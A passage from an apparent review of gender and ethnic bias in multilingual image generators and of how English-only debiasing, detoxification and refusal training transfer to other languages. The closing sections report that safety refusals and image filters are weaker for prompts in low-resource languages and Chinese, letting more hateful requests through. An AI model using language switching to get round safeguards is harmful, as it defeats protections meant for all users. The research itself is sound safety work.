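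Their explanation for FLUX.1 is also doubtful. They offer no evidence for their claim that its developers trained it specifically to reflect German grammatical nuances, and their description of the model still contains an unfilled placeholder for the developer's name.

Explicitly feminine nouns had the strongest effect in both models and every language tested, so Friedrich and colleagues recommend naming the gender rather than using neutral wording. A product could do this automatically by using the feminine noun in the prompts for half of its pictures. But someone would have to carefully supply the right forms for each language. One of MAGBIG's own French prompts has "une agent d'assurance" for a female insurance agent, where the usual feminine is "une agente".

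Prompt revision may also undo a user's careful choice of words. Doyen and Todirascu gave six language models general instructions in French and checked the answers for bias toward masculine generics. About 79% of the answers showed this bias when the instruction contained a masculine generic, and about 28% did when it contained none. The models rarely used gender-fair forms without being prompted. The study tested text answers rather than image prompts, but an image generator that uses a similar model to expand French prompts could put back a masculine noun that the user had deliberately avoided.

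### English and German in BAFIS

Klassert and colleagues reused MAGBIG's English and German prompts for 151 occupations and added prompts for groups, such as "a group of accountants". They ran 1,057 prompts through DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev, Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, generating four pictures per prompt with each model. The resulting data set, BAFIS, has 21,140 pictures.

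Klassert and colleagues chose their models very differently from MAGBIG. They required only that a model return a picture for a German prompt, whether or not it could interpret German. Saeed and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a close relative of one of these models, as supporting only English. When Klassert and colleagues asked people to compare pictures, they left Playground out of the German comparisons.

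Midjourney, Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 drew more than 55% men in both languages. DALL-E 3 was about even, and FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men. That is unusual, but *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which tested six open models, also found that FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men in most roles. The paper found the model sensitive to wording too. Across the models, the word "corporate" tended to produce more men and "beautiful" more women. That sensitivity may be why Böckling and colleagues got mostly men when they asked FLUX.1 for groups of scientists and engineers.

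The German pictures look more balanced when broken down by type of job. The first two columns of figures below give the published share of women, averaged over all five models. The last column is a rough estimate.

| Type of job | English | German, as published | German, without feminine wordings (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative and office | 56% | 47% | 38% |
| Business and management | 37% | 40% | 30% |
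| Construction and maintenance | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| Healthcare and social services | 72% | 59% | 52% |
| Service and hospitality | 49% | 45% | 35% |
| Technical and engineering | 26% | 34% | 23% |

Klassert and colleagues conclude from the published figures that gender bias was lower in German in every category except service and hospitality. In construction, for instance, the share of women doubled. This would be surprising for a language with masculine job titles, and may be due to the mix of prompts.

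BAFIS words its English prompts in three ways: direct, indirect and group. The paper describes two more wordings for German, feminine nouns and the gender star. It reports 453 prompts for English, which is three wordings of 151 occupations, and 604 for German, so at least 151 of the German prompts must use feminine nouns or the star. The researchers excluded feminine nouns when they calculated MAD, because an equal split of men and women would be the wrong target. They don't mention doing the same for the figures by type of job.

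The estimate assumes that a quarter of the German prompts used feminine nouns and produced only women, and that group pictures show four faces each while other pictures show one. The pictures from those prompts would then contain one in seven of the German faces. Without them, the German pictures would have fewer women than the English ones in five of the six categories, and German would be closer than English to an even split only in construction and healthcare. The real numbers could be quite different, but the published comparison is too weak to support the claim that German is less biased.

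The direct prompts allow a fairer comparison, since both languages have them. With these prompts, Playground drew men about 70% of the time in English and more than 80% in German. Stable Diffusion 3 also exceeded 80% in German. The researchers found no significant gender difference between the languages on MAD. This fits the pattern in MAGBIG, where a shift towards men could raise the MAD score for some jobs and lower it for others.

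BAFIS also seems to confirm that neutral wording helps. In all five models and both languages, indirect and group prompts together had a lower MAD than direct ones. But part of that difference may come from the larger number of people in group pictures. Chance alone gives a MAD of about 0.19 for four portraits but only about 0.09 for four group pictures with five people each, so a group prompt can score better even if the model is no fairer. MAGBIG's comparison doesn't have this problem because every prompt there has 100 pictures.

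### Whiter faces for German prompts

The difference between the languages is much clearer for ethnicity. FairFace sorted the faces in BAFIS into White, Black, Asian and Indian, and Klassert and colleagues report the following shares of White faces.

| Model | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
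| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

In Stable Diffusion 3, the share of Black faces fell from 8% to 0.5%, and the share of Indian faces fell by about as much. Only Playground moved the other way, and the shift was small. Feminine nouns are unlikely to explain a change as large as Stable Diffusion 3's, since "Buchhalterin" (female accountant) doesn't specify ethnicity.

Böckling and colleagues found the same thing with FLUX.1. Its images showed 35 people of colour, not counting people the researchers perceived as Asian, and 33 of the 35 came from English prompts. People of colour, counted this way, made up 14% of the people in the English images and 0.3% of those in the German ones.

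A model might draw whiter people in German because German captions mostly accompany pictures of people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and it has learned that association. The results in *SoS* support this to some extent. Stable Diffusion 3 had a strong overall tendency to follow the language of the prompt over its meaning, even when the prompt named a nationality. The prompts in BAFIS name none, so the language is one of the few clues available. Alternatively, the model may process the German prompt poorly and fall back on a default face, which happens to be white.

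Whether this counts as bias again depends on the target. Most people in Germany are white, so a workforce target would allow a higher white share in German than an equal-shares target would. But at 97%, the images show almost no one else, and German speakers of colour use these products too.

Visitors to the BAFIS website seem to have noticed that most of DALL-E 3's rivals drew far more white faces in German. They saw pictures from two models for the same prompt and chose the less biased set, and the researchers used these votes to calculate ratings like those of chess players. In English, DALL-E 3 scored 1050, about the same as Midjourney (1061) and Stable Diffusion 3 (1033). In German it scored 1157 and the next best model only 961, which means DALL-E 3 would win about three out of four comparisons between the two. The German ratings rest on just 208 comparisons, and a vote on "bias" covered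 gender as well as ethnicity, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but DALL-E 3 led in German and not in English.

DALL-E 3 is the model with a known correction, OpenAI's instruction to GPT-4 to describe people more diversely when it rewrites a prompt. The shares of Black, Asian and Indian faces were also similar in the two languages: 16% in English and 13% in German for Black faces, 17% and 15% for Asian faces, and 23% and 25% for Indian faces. None of the German prompts named a country, so DALL-E 3 doesn't appear to have inferred from the language that the people should be white. Similar shares would be expected if the correction reached German through translation, but there are no figures for DALL-E 3 without the instruction, so the similarity could have another cause.

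Böckling and colleagues got very different results from DALL-E 3, which drew mostly young white people in their study. They counted only 21 people of colour and 156 people they perceived as Asian among about 1,600. They asked for groups instead of portraits and judged the faces by eye, but that hardly accounts for such a large disagreement. The 21 people of colour were spread evenly between English and German prompts, so in this study too, DALL-E 3 did not show the sharp drop that FLUX.1 had in German.

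## Low-resource and heavily inflected languages

German was a fairly easy case for MAGBIG and BAFIS. Developers have plenty of German text and captioned images, and a German noun has only a few forms. Many languages lack one or both of these advantages. A low-resource language has little text and few captioned images for training. In a morphologically rich language, one word takes many forms, with different endings for case, gender, number or possession.

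A language can be heavily inflected without being low-resource, or the reverse. Finnish nouns take many forms because the language has about 15 cases, but Finnish has no grammatical gender and there is a fair amount of Finnish text online. Chinese has neither problem, since it has huge amounts of data and almost no inflectional endings.

The results in *SoS* suggest that word endings alone don't cause a model's images to depart from a prompt's meaning. With FLUX.1-dev, the language of the prompt overrode its meaning in Chinese, which has few word endings, as well as in Finnish. AltDiffusion's images mostly followed the meaning of Turkish prompts but the language of Finnish ones, even though both languages stack endings in much the same way and neither is among the nine languages covered by the version in that study.

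### When a low bias score means confusion

Friedrich and colleagues tested models in several unsupported languages, meaning languages the developers didn't intentionally train them on. MultiFusion officially supports five European languages, but it also returned faces for Arabic and Japanese prompts, and AltDiffusion returned faces for prompts in German, which it doesn't support. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) was much lower in these languages than in the supported ones, and close to chance.

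The pictures behind those results matched the prompts much less well, and some prompts needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 visible faces, so the scores shouldn't be read alone as the fairest in the benchmark. The team stopped testing a language once five occupations had each taken more than 1,000 attempts. MultiFusion reached that limit in Korean and Chinese. The team also discarded the Kandinsky 2 models, although their developers call them multilingual.

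The arithmetic is simple. If a model ignores the occupation, women make up the same share *q* of the pictures for every job, and apart from chance:

MAD = |*q* − 0.5|

A model that draws random people, half of them women, therefore gets an excellent score. A model that draws male faces by default gets a terrible score, close to 0.5, even if it has no stereotypes about particular jobs. Neither score measures how the model depicts doctors.

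Partial comprehension is harder to spot. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures show a doctor and the other 60 show random people. If 32 of the doctors and 30 of the others are men, the whole set is 62% male, a deviation of 0.12 from an even split. Among the doctors alone, 80% are men, a deviation of 0.30. A score based on all the pictures would understate the skew by more than half.

A fairness test therefore needs a comprehension test on the same pictures. Friedrich and colleagues count the attempts and use CLIP to measure how well each picture matches the job title. But CLIP tends to place "CEO" closer to pictures of men, so a correction that adds women could lower the match score even if every picture shows a CEO.

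Prompts that state a gender are a useful extra check. In the supported languages, feminine nouns produced almost only women. If a model draws men for the Finnish "naislääkäri" ("woman doctor"), its score for plain "lääkäri" ("doctor") is weak evidence about its gender bias.

### Swans and turbans: the Indic languages in 2024

Comprehension tests for other languages are older than the fairness tests. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) proposed a way to measure whether a model depicts concrete nouns as well when prompted in languages such as Hebrew and Indonesian as in its training language.

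In *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages*, Mittal, Sudan and colleagues (2024) introduced IndicTTI, a benchmark of 1,000 full-sentence photo captions in English and 27 Indic languages. They count 30 Indic languages because Kashmiri, Manipuri and Sindhi each appear in two scripts. They generated four pictures per caption with Stable Diffusion v1.5, AltDiffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 3. Because Midjourney and DALL-E 3 charge for use, they tested only 200 captions on Midjourney and 50 on DALL-E 3. Their main comparison uses the 40 captions they tested on all four models.

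The researchers compared each generated picture with the original photograph and with the English caption. They also had software write an English caption for the generated picture, and compared the two captions:

score = similarity(original English caption, caption of the generated picture)

None of these measures relies on interpreting Hindi or Tamil text, which is sensible because a weak text encoder would distort the results. The table gives the caption scores as percentages.

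| Prompt language | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | AltDiffusion | Midjourney | DALL-E 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 65 | 58 | 64 | 66 |
| Hindi | 7 | 17 | 11 | 64 |
| Punjabi | 9 | 18 | 9 | 63 |
| Tamil | 7 | 18 | 13 | 54 |
| Sanskrit | 8 | 18 | 12 | 51 |
| Manipuri, Bengali script | 7 | 12 | 10 | 35 |
| Bodo | 6 | 12 | 12 | 29 |
| Manipuri, Meitei script | 10 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Santali | 11 | 14 | 11 | 11 |

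Stable Diffusion's scores of 6 to 11 are probably close to what an unrelated picture would get. A Punjabi prompt for a swan produced three men in turbans. For the same prompt, AltDiffusion produced a couple, the man in a turban. Punjabi prompts often produced men in turbans, though not always. Midjourney produced stereotypically Indian women from a Hindi prompt for a man in a brown jacket. Sanskrit prompts tended to produce Hindu gods in Stable Diffusion, and prompts in Arabic script often produced burqas and niqabs.

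Editing the concept "doctor" is unlikely to help if a model draws men in turbans when the user asks for a swan. Making the model draw more women in general might balance the pictures for Punjabi, but it would worsen the imbalance in some other languages, because Mittal and colleagues found that three of the four models frequently drew women for Indic prompts.

A model can also produce similar pictures for the same caption in different languages without understanding the caption. Midjourney scored higher than AltDiffusion on a measure of this similarity (26.8% against 23.7%), even though its pictures followed the Indic captions less well. If captions in two languages produce the same wrong pictures, the share of women in those pictures will also be the same, and a researcher could mistake that for successful transfer of the debiasing.

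DALL-E 3 did far better, probably because it rewrote the prompts in English, as it did in the later tests by Urman and colleagues. But it failed on Santali and on Manipuri in the Meitei script. When the researchers gave ChatGPT such prompts, it identified the language or script, made up a scene from the associated culture, and passed that description to DALL-E 3. Debiasing done in English might still affect the people in that scene, but the scene was not what the user had asked for.

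The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how well an image generator handles it. DALL-E 3 scored 11 in Santali, which has 7.3 million native speakers, and 51 in Sanskrit, which has about 20,000. Sanskrit's large religious literature may explain its higher score. The writing system also seems to matter, since Manipuri scored 35 in the Bengali script and 11 in its own. However, the two sets of Manipuri prompts came from different translation systems, which may account for part of that gap.

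One result suggests that training an image generator on some languages can improve its comprehension of others. The AltDiffusion scores in the table are for a version trained on English and Chinese. In a version trained on nine languages, none of them Indic, the Hindi score rose from 17 to 30 and the Bengali score from 17 to 27. The text encoder had probably learned some Hindi and Bengali from plain text, and training on more languages helped connect that knowledge to pictures. The Santali score didn't improve (14 to 13), and the English score fell from 58 to 53.

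### What newer models do

Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) addressed the shortage of captions by generating more. Their model, NeoBabel, supports English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian, and starts from Gemma-2, a multilingual language model. They used software to write new English captions for most of their 39 million images, then machine-translated the captions or labels of about 17 million. Hindi and Persian got as many captioned images as French.

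NeoBabel scored 0.75 on a six-language version of GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The next best model, BLIP3-o 8B, scored 0.64. Derakhshani and colleagues report that NeoBabel runs 2.8 times as fast as a system that translates prompts into English before generating, and uses 59% less memory. They also argue against translating first, partly because words such as the Dutch "gezellig" (roughly, cosy and convivial) have no English equivalent. This argument is a little odd, because NeoBabel's own Dutch captions are translations from English and would contain "gezellig" only where the translator chose it.

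This way of making data helps with debiasing because the captions in all six languages are paired with the same 17 million images. A developer who rebalanced the images of doctors would do so for Hindi and Persian as well as English. However, any uncorrected skew in the images also affects every language.

Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PAMUK-BENCH*, show that the gap is still large in open models. They translated 10,200 English prompts into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian and tested four generators. The table gives CLIP match scores for two of them, always measured against the English text. The first figure in each pair is for the original model, and the second is for the same model after extra training in that language.

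| Prompt language | PixArt-Sigma | Scale-RAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| French | 23.5 → 25.4 | 23.5 → 25.9 |
| Italian | 22.1 → 25.2 | 21.2 → 25.7 |
| Danish | 19.2 → 24.8 | 16.5 → 25.4 |
| Romanian | 17.7 → 24.6 | 17.6 → 25.4 |
| Hindi | 6.2 → 23.2 | 11.4 → 25.0 |
| Arabic | 4.9 → 19.4 | 12.3 → 25.2 |

Before the extra training, Arabic and Hindi scored worst by a wide margin. Both languages have many speakers and plenty of text, but PixArt-Sigma's text encoder was trained mainly on English, and the researchers had to convert both scripts to Latin letters for it. Scale-RAE uses Qwen, a multilingual language model, and did better in these two languages. Inflection doesn't explain the ranking, since Romanian nouns have more forms than Danish ones and the two languages scored about the same.

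The extra training used about 8,000 prompts in each language. For PixArt-Sigma, the researchers trained a small set of added weights in the text encoder so that a translated prompt would give the same noise prediction as the English prompt gave in the original model:

loss = ‖ N_new(Hindi prompt) − N_original(English prompt) ‖²

This closed about 85% of the gap between Hindi and English for PixArt-Sigma and about 90% for Scale-RAE, which was trained to match the English signal one step earlier.

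If the training works as intended, a Hindi prompt for a doctor should produce the same kind of people as the English prompt, including any skew. A model that used to draw random people for Hindi prompts might then see its Hindi MAD rise, perhaps from 0.05 to 0.35, because it had learned what the prompts meant. Someone who looked only at the bias score would conclude that the training had done harm.

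A developer could use the same method to extend an English correction to Hindi, by debiasing the model in English first and then training the Hindi prompts to match the corrected output. This looks like one of the more promising approaches for a language the model handles badly, but the tests by Gheorghe and colleagues don't show whether it works. They measure how well the pictures fit the prompt and how much people would like them, but not who is in them.

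The translations could also distort the results. Gheorghe and colleagues point out that Arabic, Hindi, Romanian and French often require a choice of gender where English has a neutral word such as "doctor", and that the machine translations they started from have their own biases. They also told their reviewers to put faithfulness to the English ahead of good style in the other language, so a user in Bucharest may well phrase a prompt differently. Even the three Romanian reviewers, who corrected the same drafts, produced identical wording only 42% of the time.

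*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduces LingT2I, a benchmark with 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages, and reports "linguistic inequality" even among these. Image generators are likely to perform worse still in low-resource languages.

*Where Culture Fades* reports that current multilingual models often produce culturally neutral or English-biased pictures for prompts in other languages, which is nearly the reverse of the turban problem. The two models it examined closely had the cultural knowledge, but the prompts didn't activate it enough. That is bad for a user who wants an Indian street scene, but it may help debiasing, because a Hindi prompt that gets the English default would presumably also get a correction to that default.

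### One doctor, many word forms

Even a model that handles a language well may treat forms of the same word differently. The table lists some forms of the Finnish "lääkäri" and the Polish "lekarz", both meaning "doctor", along with the feminine Polish "lekarka". The token splits are invented, and real ones differ between models.

| Form | Where it appears | Possible tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lääkäri | "a doctor" | lääkäri |
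| lääkäristä | "a photo of a doctor" | lääkäri + stä |
| lääkärin | "a photo of a doctor's face" | lääkäri + n |
| lääkäriä | "two doctors" | lääkäri + ä |
| lääkäreitä | "a group of doctors" | lääk + äre + itä |
| lekarz | "a doctor" (masculine) | lekarz |
| lekarza | "a photo of a doctor" (masculine) | lekarz + a |
| lekarka | "a doctor" (feminine) | lekar + ka |
| lekarki | "a photo of a doctor" (feminine) | lekar + ki |

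The usual Finnish translation of "a photo of a doctor" is "valokuva lääkäristä", which doesn't contain the dictionary form "lääkäri" as a separate word. German nouns also change form, though less. MAGBIG's German prompt for a dental assistant reads "Ein Foto vom Gesicht eines Zahnarzthelfers", so its score is for the genitive "Zahnarzthelfers" with the article "eines", not for the plain "Zahnarzthelfer".

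A correction that matches whole words against a list would miss the Finnish word "lääkäristä" if the list had only the base form, "lääkäri" (doctor). Searching for "lääkäri" inside longer words would catch it, but not the plural "lääkäreitä", where the *i* has become an *e*. The search would also catch "hammaslääkäri" (dentist) and "eläinlääkäri" (vet), which may need a different correction.

An edit to the model's weights can also affect word forms that don't exactly match the one the developer edited. By the simple formula for concept edits, the share of a correction that reaches another text is roughly the cosine similarity between its embedding and the edited text's. If "lääkäristä" had a similarity of 0.95 to the edited form and "lääkäreitä" only 0.6, they would get about 95% and 60% of the correction. A user who asked for one doctor might then see a fairly even mix of men and women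 over many pictures, while a user who asked for a group might still see mostly men.

A good text encoder should prevent this. The ending in "lääkäristä" mostly marks the word's role in the sentence, and an encoder trained on enough Finnish will place it close to the word's other forms. But scarce data and inflection make each other worse. Suppose a training set mentions doctors 1,500 times in each language. Apart from possessives, the English mentions all use "doctor" or "doctors". The Finnish mentions are spread over dozens of forms, and the rarer ones might appear only a few times or not at all.

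In Polish, the endings also mark gender. The final *a* marks a feminine noun in "lekarka", but in "lekarza" it is the genitive ending of the masculine noun. A gender direction learned from "lekarz" and "lekarka" might therefore fit "lekarza" and "lekarki" less well. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the shared ending in the German gender star seems to make the pictures show more women.

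The hypothesis that word forms leave some bias uncorrected is still untested. MAGBIG uses one sentence pattern for all its direct job prompts, so it can't compare grammatical cases. *SoS* comes closer, though not by design, because its templates include "A German person" and "A photo of a German person". In natural Finnish, these would be "saksalainen henkilö" and "valokuva saksalaisesta henkilöstä", with different endings on the words for "German" and "person". The researchers pooled the templates, and report that a separate check with other wordings changed their scores little. That is mildly reassuring about word forms, but the scores measure whether a picture follows the prompt's meaning or its language, not the gender of the person in it.

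Turkish would be a good language for testing whether word endings weaken a correction made in English, because it has many endings and no grammatical gender. *AltDiffusion* (2024) describes an image generator that covers 18 languages, including Turkish, Polish, Ukrainian and Russian. A researcher could debias it in English and compare its images for "bir doktor" ("a doctor") and "bir doktorun fotoğrafı" ("a photo of a doctor"), where "doktor" takes the ending "-un", before and after the correction. The same two prompts in English would show how much of any difference comes from adding "a photo of". If the longer prompt weakened the correction more in Turkish than in English, the ending would be a plausible cause.

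The hypothesis matters less for some systems. A product that translates prompts into English turns both "lääkäri" and "lääkäristä" into "doctor". Steering vectors and general-purpose adapters push the picture towards a gender whatever the prompt says, so they shouldn't depend much on the word's ending either.

### Bias studies beyond the usual languages

Among the Slavic languages, Russian has the most direct evidence. It is one of the five gendered languages in Saeed and colleagues' study of grammatical gender. *RusCode* (2025) also uses Russian, but it tests whether models such as DALL-E 3, Kandinsky 3.1 and YandexART 2 can depict Russian culture accurately, which a model could do while still showing all engineers as men.

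Mittal and colleagues collected pictures for South Asia that cover far more languages than any of the gender studies do. They describe who tends to appear in the pictures but don't report the shares of men and women by occupation. Lyu and colleagues tested three commercial systems in Hindi but didn't measure gender.

*SoS* includes Turkish and Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia. Although the Amharic prompts named people of 171 different identities, descriptions of more than 20% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 3 made from them contained words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". The tests of multilingual CLIP models include Xhosa, but they used existing portraits rather than generated ones.

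The pictures generated for *SoS* could give a first look at gender in several of these languages without generating new ones. A third of the prompts ask for a "person" of a given identity, which makes 513 pictures for each model and language, and the researchers say they will release their data. A count of the men and women in the Turkish, Hindi and Amharic pictures would be rough, because the prompts name no occupations and each produced only one picture. The count would also have to leave out pictures that don't show a person, and there could be many of these for some models.

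## English-only fairness and safety training in language models

Counting the faces in the *SoS* pictures would show how languages differ, but not whether a correction made in English had changed the results in any language. Several teams have tested this in language models that produce only text. They train a model on English examples to make it less biased or less toxic, and measure its bias or toxicity in other languages before and after.

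Their results matter for image generators, which now contain language models that may revise or encode the prompt. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a "thinking mode" can turn a basic prompt into a fully worked-out picture. OpenAI also uses text classifiers to block some requests before the image model receives them. If fairness training in English changed how such a language model handles German, the pictures for "Doktor" could change too.

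The evidence for image generators is still indirect. Most of the training studies used small open models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than those in today's products, and they scored text rather than images. A model that has stopped producing insults may still draw fewer women than men as doctors.

### Two ways of training on English

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) ran the broadest study, *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They first tested whether seven open models would continue prompts in the same language, using 20 languages including English. Outside English, Llama 3 did so only 15% of the time, Mistral 31% and the smaller Gemma 2 54%, so they dropped these three. They trained the other four: Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and the larger Gemma 2.

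Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good text. To reduce bias, the training used about 95,000 sentences from Panda, a data set in which people had changed the gender, ethnicity or age of the person described, for example changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". To reduce toxicity, it used harmless comments from news websites.

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad. The version they chose, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes:

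loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new P(good) / old P(good)) − ln(new P(bad) / old P(bad))])

P is the probability the model gives to an answer before (old) or after (new) training. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, limits how far the new model moves from the old one. The training data had 1,100 pairs for bias and 25,000 for toxicity.

Two of the bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one that reverses the stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal. The third, MBBQ, includes questions whose context doesn't contain the answer. Its score for these is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that contradict it, so 0 is ideal. For toxicity, the model completes each hostile prompt 25 times, and the score is the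 toxicity of the most toxic completion, from 0 to 1, averaged across prompts.

Before any training, all seven models looked less biased outside English on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, Llama 3.1 scored 68 in English and averaged 59 in the other languages. But a model that can't interpret the sentences picks at random and gets the ideal score of 50. MBBQ reduces this problem by dropping questions that the model fails when ordinary first names replace the social groups. On MBBQ's ambiguous questions, all seven models were more biased outside English. The benchmarks cover different languages, so comprehension may not explain the whole reversal. Poor comprehension can also produce misleadingly low MAD scores in languages that an image generator doesn't support.

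### What the English training changed

Supervised training on Panda reduced bias outside English on all three benchmarks in nearly all cases. Preference optimization reduced it consistently only in the two Aya models. This may be because there were few preference pairs, since supervised training on the good answers from those pairs didn't work either.

For toxicity, the ranking of the two methods reversed. The table gives the average toxicity score in languages other than English. Both methods used the same good answers, but only preference optimization also used the bad ones.

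| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 23 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Harmless English text made all four models more toxic in other languages. Learning what to avoid seems to have been essential.

Panda covers only gender, ethnicity and age. In English, Llama 3.1's bias on MBBQ fell only for age and gender, but in the other languages most other kinds of bias fell as well. This is odd, because one would expect a correction to affect fewer kinds of bias in another language. Perhaps the training partly just disrupted the model outside English.

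It certainly did some damage. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that whenever a correction carried over, at least one measure of language ability got worse. After training on Panda, the models answered general questions less accurately, wrote less varied text and more often used the wrong language. Preference optimization against toxicity made the Aya models less fluent, and made Llama 3.1 more likely to leave the language of the prompt. (The toxicity scores count only completions in the right language, so the switching doesn't explain the improvement.)

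These drawbacks would matter differently in an image generator. A chatbot fails if it answers a German question in English, but a language model that revises a German image prompt in English is doing what DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 did with every prompt in WORLDVIEW. The loss of variety could be worse, since similar revised prompts would probably produce similar pictures.

### Does the amount of training data predict transfer?

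Detoxification in English carried over well to French, Portuguese, German and Swedish, and less well to Dutch. Debiasing, measured by CrowS-Pairs, was weak in Maltese and Catalan, and also in Spanish, even though it has plenty of data. On MBBQ, Dutch and Turkish improved more than English.

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared each language's improvement with its similarity to English and with its share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. They used that share as a stand-in for training data, which most developers don't disclose. Similarity in grammar, language family or geography didn't reliably predict improvement. Common Crawl share was a better predictor for toxicity, with rank correlations of −0.60 for the base version of Gemma 2 9B and −0.44 and −0.40 for the two versions of Llama 3.1. These correlations are negative because toxicity fell more in languages with more data.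 For the Aya models, the correlations were close to zero.

The paper marks those three correlations as significant at p < 0.01. But with one data point for each of the 16 non-English languages, a correlation of −0.40 has a p-value of about 0.12, and even −0.60 has a p-value slightly above 0.01. For bias, the trained version of Gemma 2 has a correlation of +0.40, the opposite of what the theory predicts. It is still plausible that a correction works less well in a language if the model was trained on little text in that language, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

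The Aya result is encouraging if it holds up. Aya's developers deliberately trained it on 23 languages, and a developer could choose a similar language model for an image generator.

### Neurons that several languages share

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that detoxifying language models in English also makes them less toxic in other languages, and they investigated why. They trained six models with DPO and tested them in 17 languages. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Larger models improved less. Llama 3, for example, only went from 64.2% to 20.1%, probably because the researchers trained just a small set of weights added to the model.

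The two studies got similar results for Aya 23. Its toxicity score fell from 0.56 to 0.30 in one and from 0.54 to 0.32 in the other. The studies aren't fully independent, though, since Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same English pairs and nearly the same settings as the other study.

The explanation concerns neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the text and then make certain words more likely. A layer adds up their contributions:

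layer output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Li and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on English comments and used it to find 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that respond to hostile English prompts and make toxic words more likely. Some of them promote words with the same meaning in many languages. Turning down just these 36 cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English-only safety training also weakened these neurons' responses in every language.

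That is good evidence, at least in one small model, that a correction made in one language can affect others through the parts of the network they share. But one of the 36 "toxic" neurons promotes "women", "girls" and their equivalents in languages including German, French and Russian, alongside words for sex. Training that suppresses this neuron might make a model mention women less. If that model revises image prompts, the pictures could show more men, whatever the language of the prompt. The study didn't test for this.

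Toxicity in mGPT fell most in the languages that the model represents similarly to English. The researchers measured this similarity by how often a prompt's embedding retrieved its English translation, and its correlation with the fall in toxicity was 0.73. Spanish, Italian and German were among the best languages, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech were the worst. This fits the earlier reasoning about text encoders, in which closely aligned words share more of a correction. Neplenbroek and colleagues found the same relation only in Gemma 2, and the reverse in Aya Expanse. But their test was slightly different, because they averaged the similarity of translated sentences instead of checking whether the correct translation was the closest.

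### Training in other languages

English may not be the best language to train in. *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 300 harmless sentences in one language at a time and then measured toxicity in seven languages. The table shows the results for Aya Expanse, whose average toxicity before training was 23 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Language of the training text | Change in average toxicity |
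| --- | --- |
| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

The paper's text reports a fall of 2.34 points for English, but its table lists that figure for Arabic. English training slightly raised toxicity even in English, by 1.4 points, so there was no benefit to carry over to other languages.

The training method probably explains why this result seems to contradict that of Li and colleagues. Beniwal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on harmless text, which also backfired for Neplenbroek and colleagues. It is less clear why Spanish and German worked. Beniwal and colleagues suggest that Indo-European languages transfer better, but Hindi is Indo-European and did worst. Each language had only 300 sentences, so the choice of sentences may matter as much as the language.

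*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) also found partial transfer from English-only training on tasks involving hate speech. Transfer was poor for slurs, which differ between languages, and the model often translated its input into English without being told to. A survey by Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) concludes that preference training can carry over to other languages, depending on how well the model aligns the languages and how much data is available for them.

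Training a model in English to refuse harmful requests seems to carry over to other languages less well than training it to avoid toxic words. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the internal signal for a refusal is much the same in different languages, but that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced a refusal signal less than 10% as strong as in English, so models may fail to refuse in these languages even if the mechanism is shared.

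### Harmful image requests that filters miss

Safety filters are the part of an image generator that researchers have compared directly across languages. In the public data for testing these filters, 98.4% of the prompts are in English, according to *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025).

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image generators with requests for hateful pictures of cartoon characters, in English and Chinese. GPT Image 2 produced a picture for 55.8% of the English prompts and 77.3% of the Chinese ones, all of them hateful. Assuming it would have drawn every picture without safeguards, the safeguards stopped 44% of the English requests and 23% of the Chinese ones, so about half of the English protection carried over to Chinese. The prompts come from only 35 scenes, each with five characters and three attempts, so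 the exact figures could easily shift.

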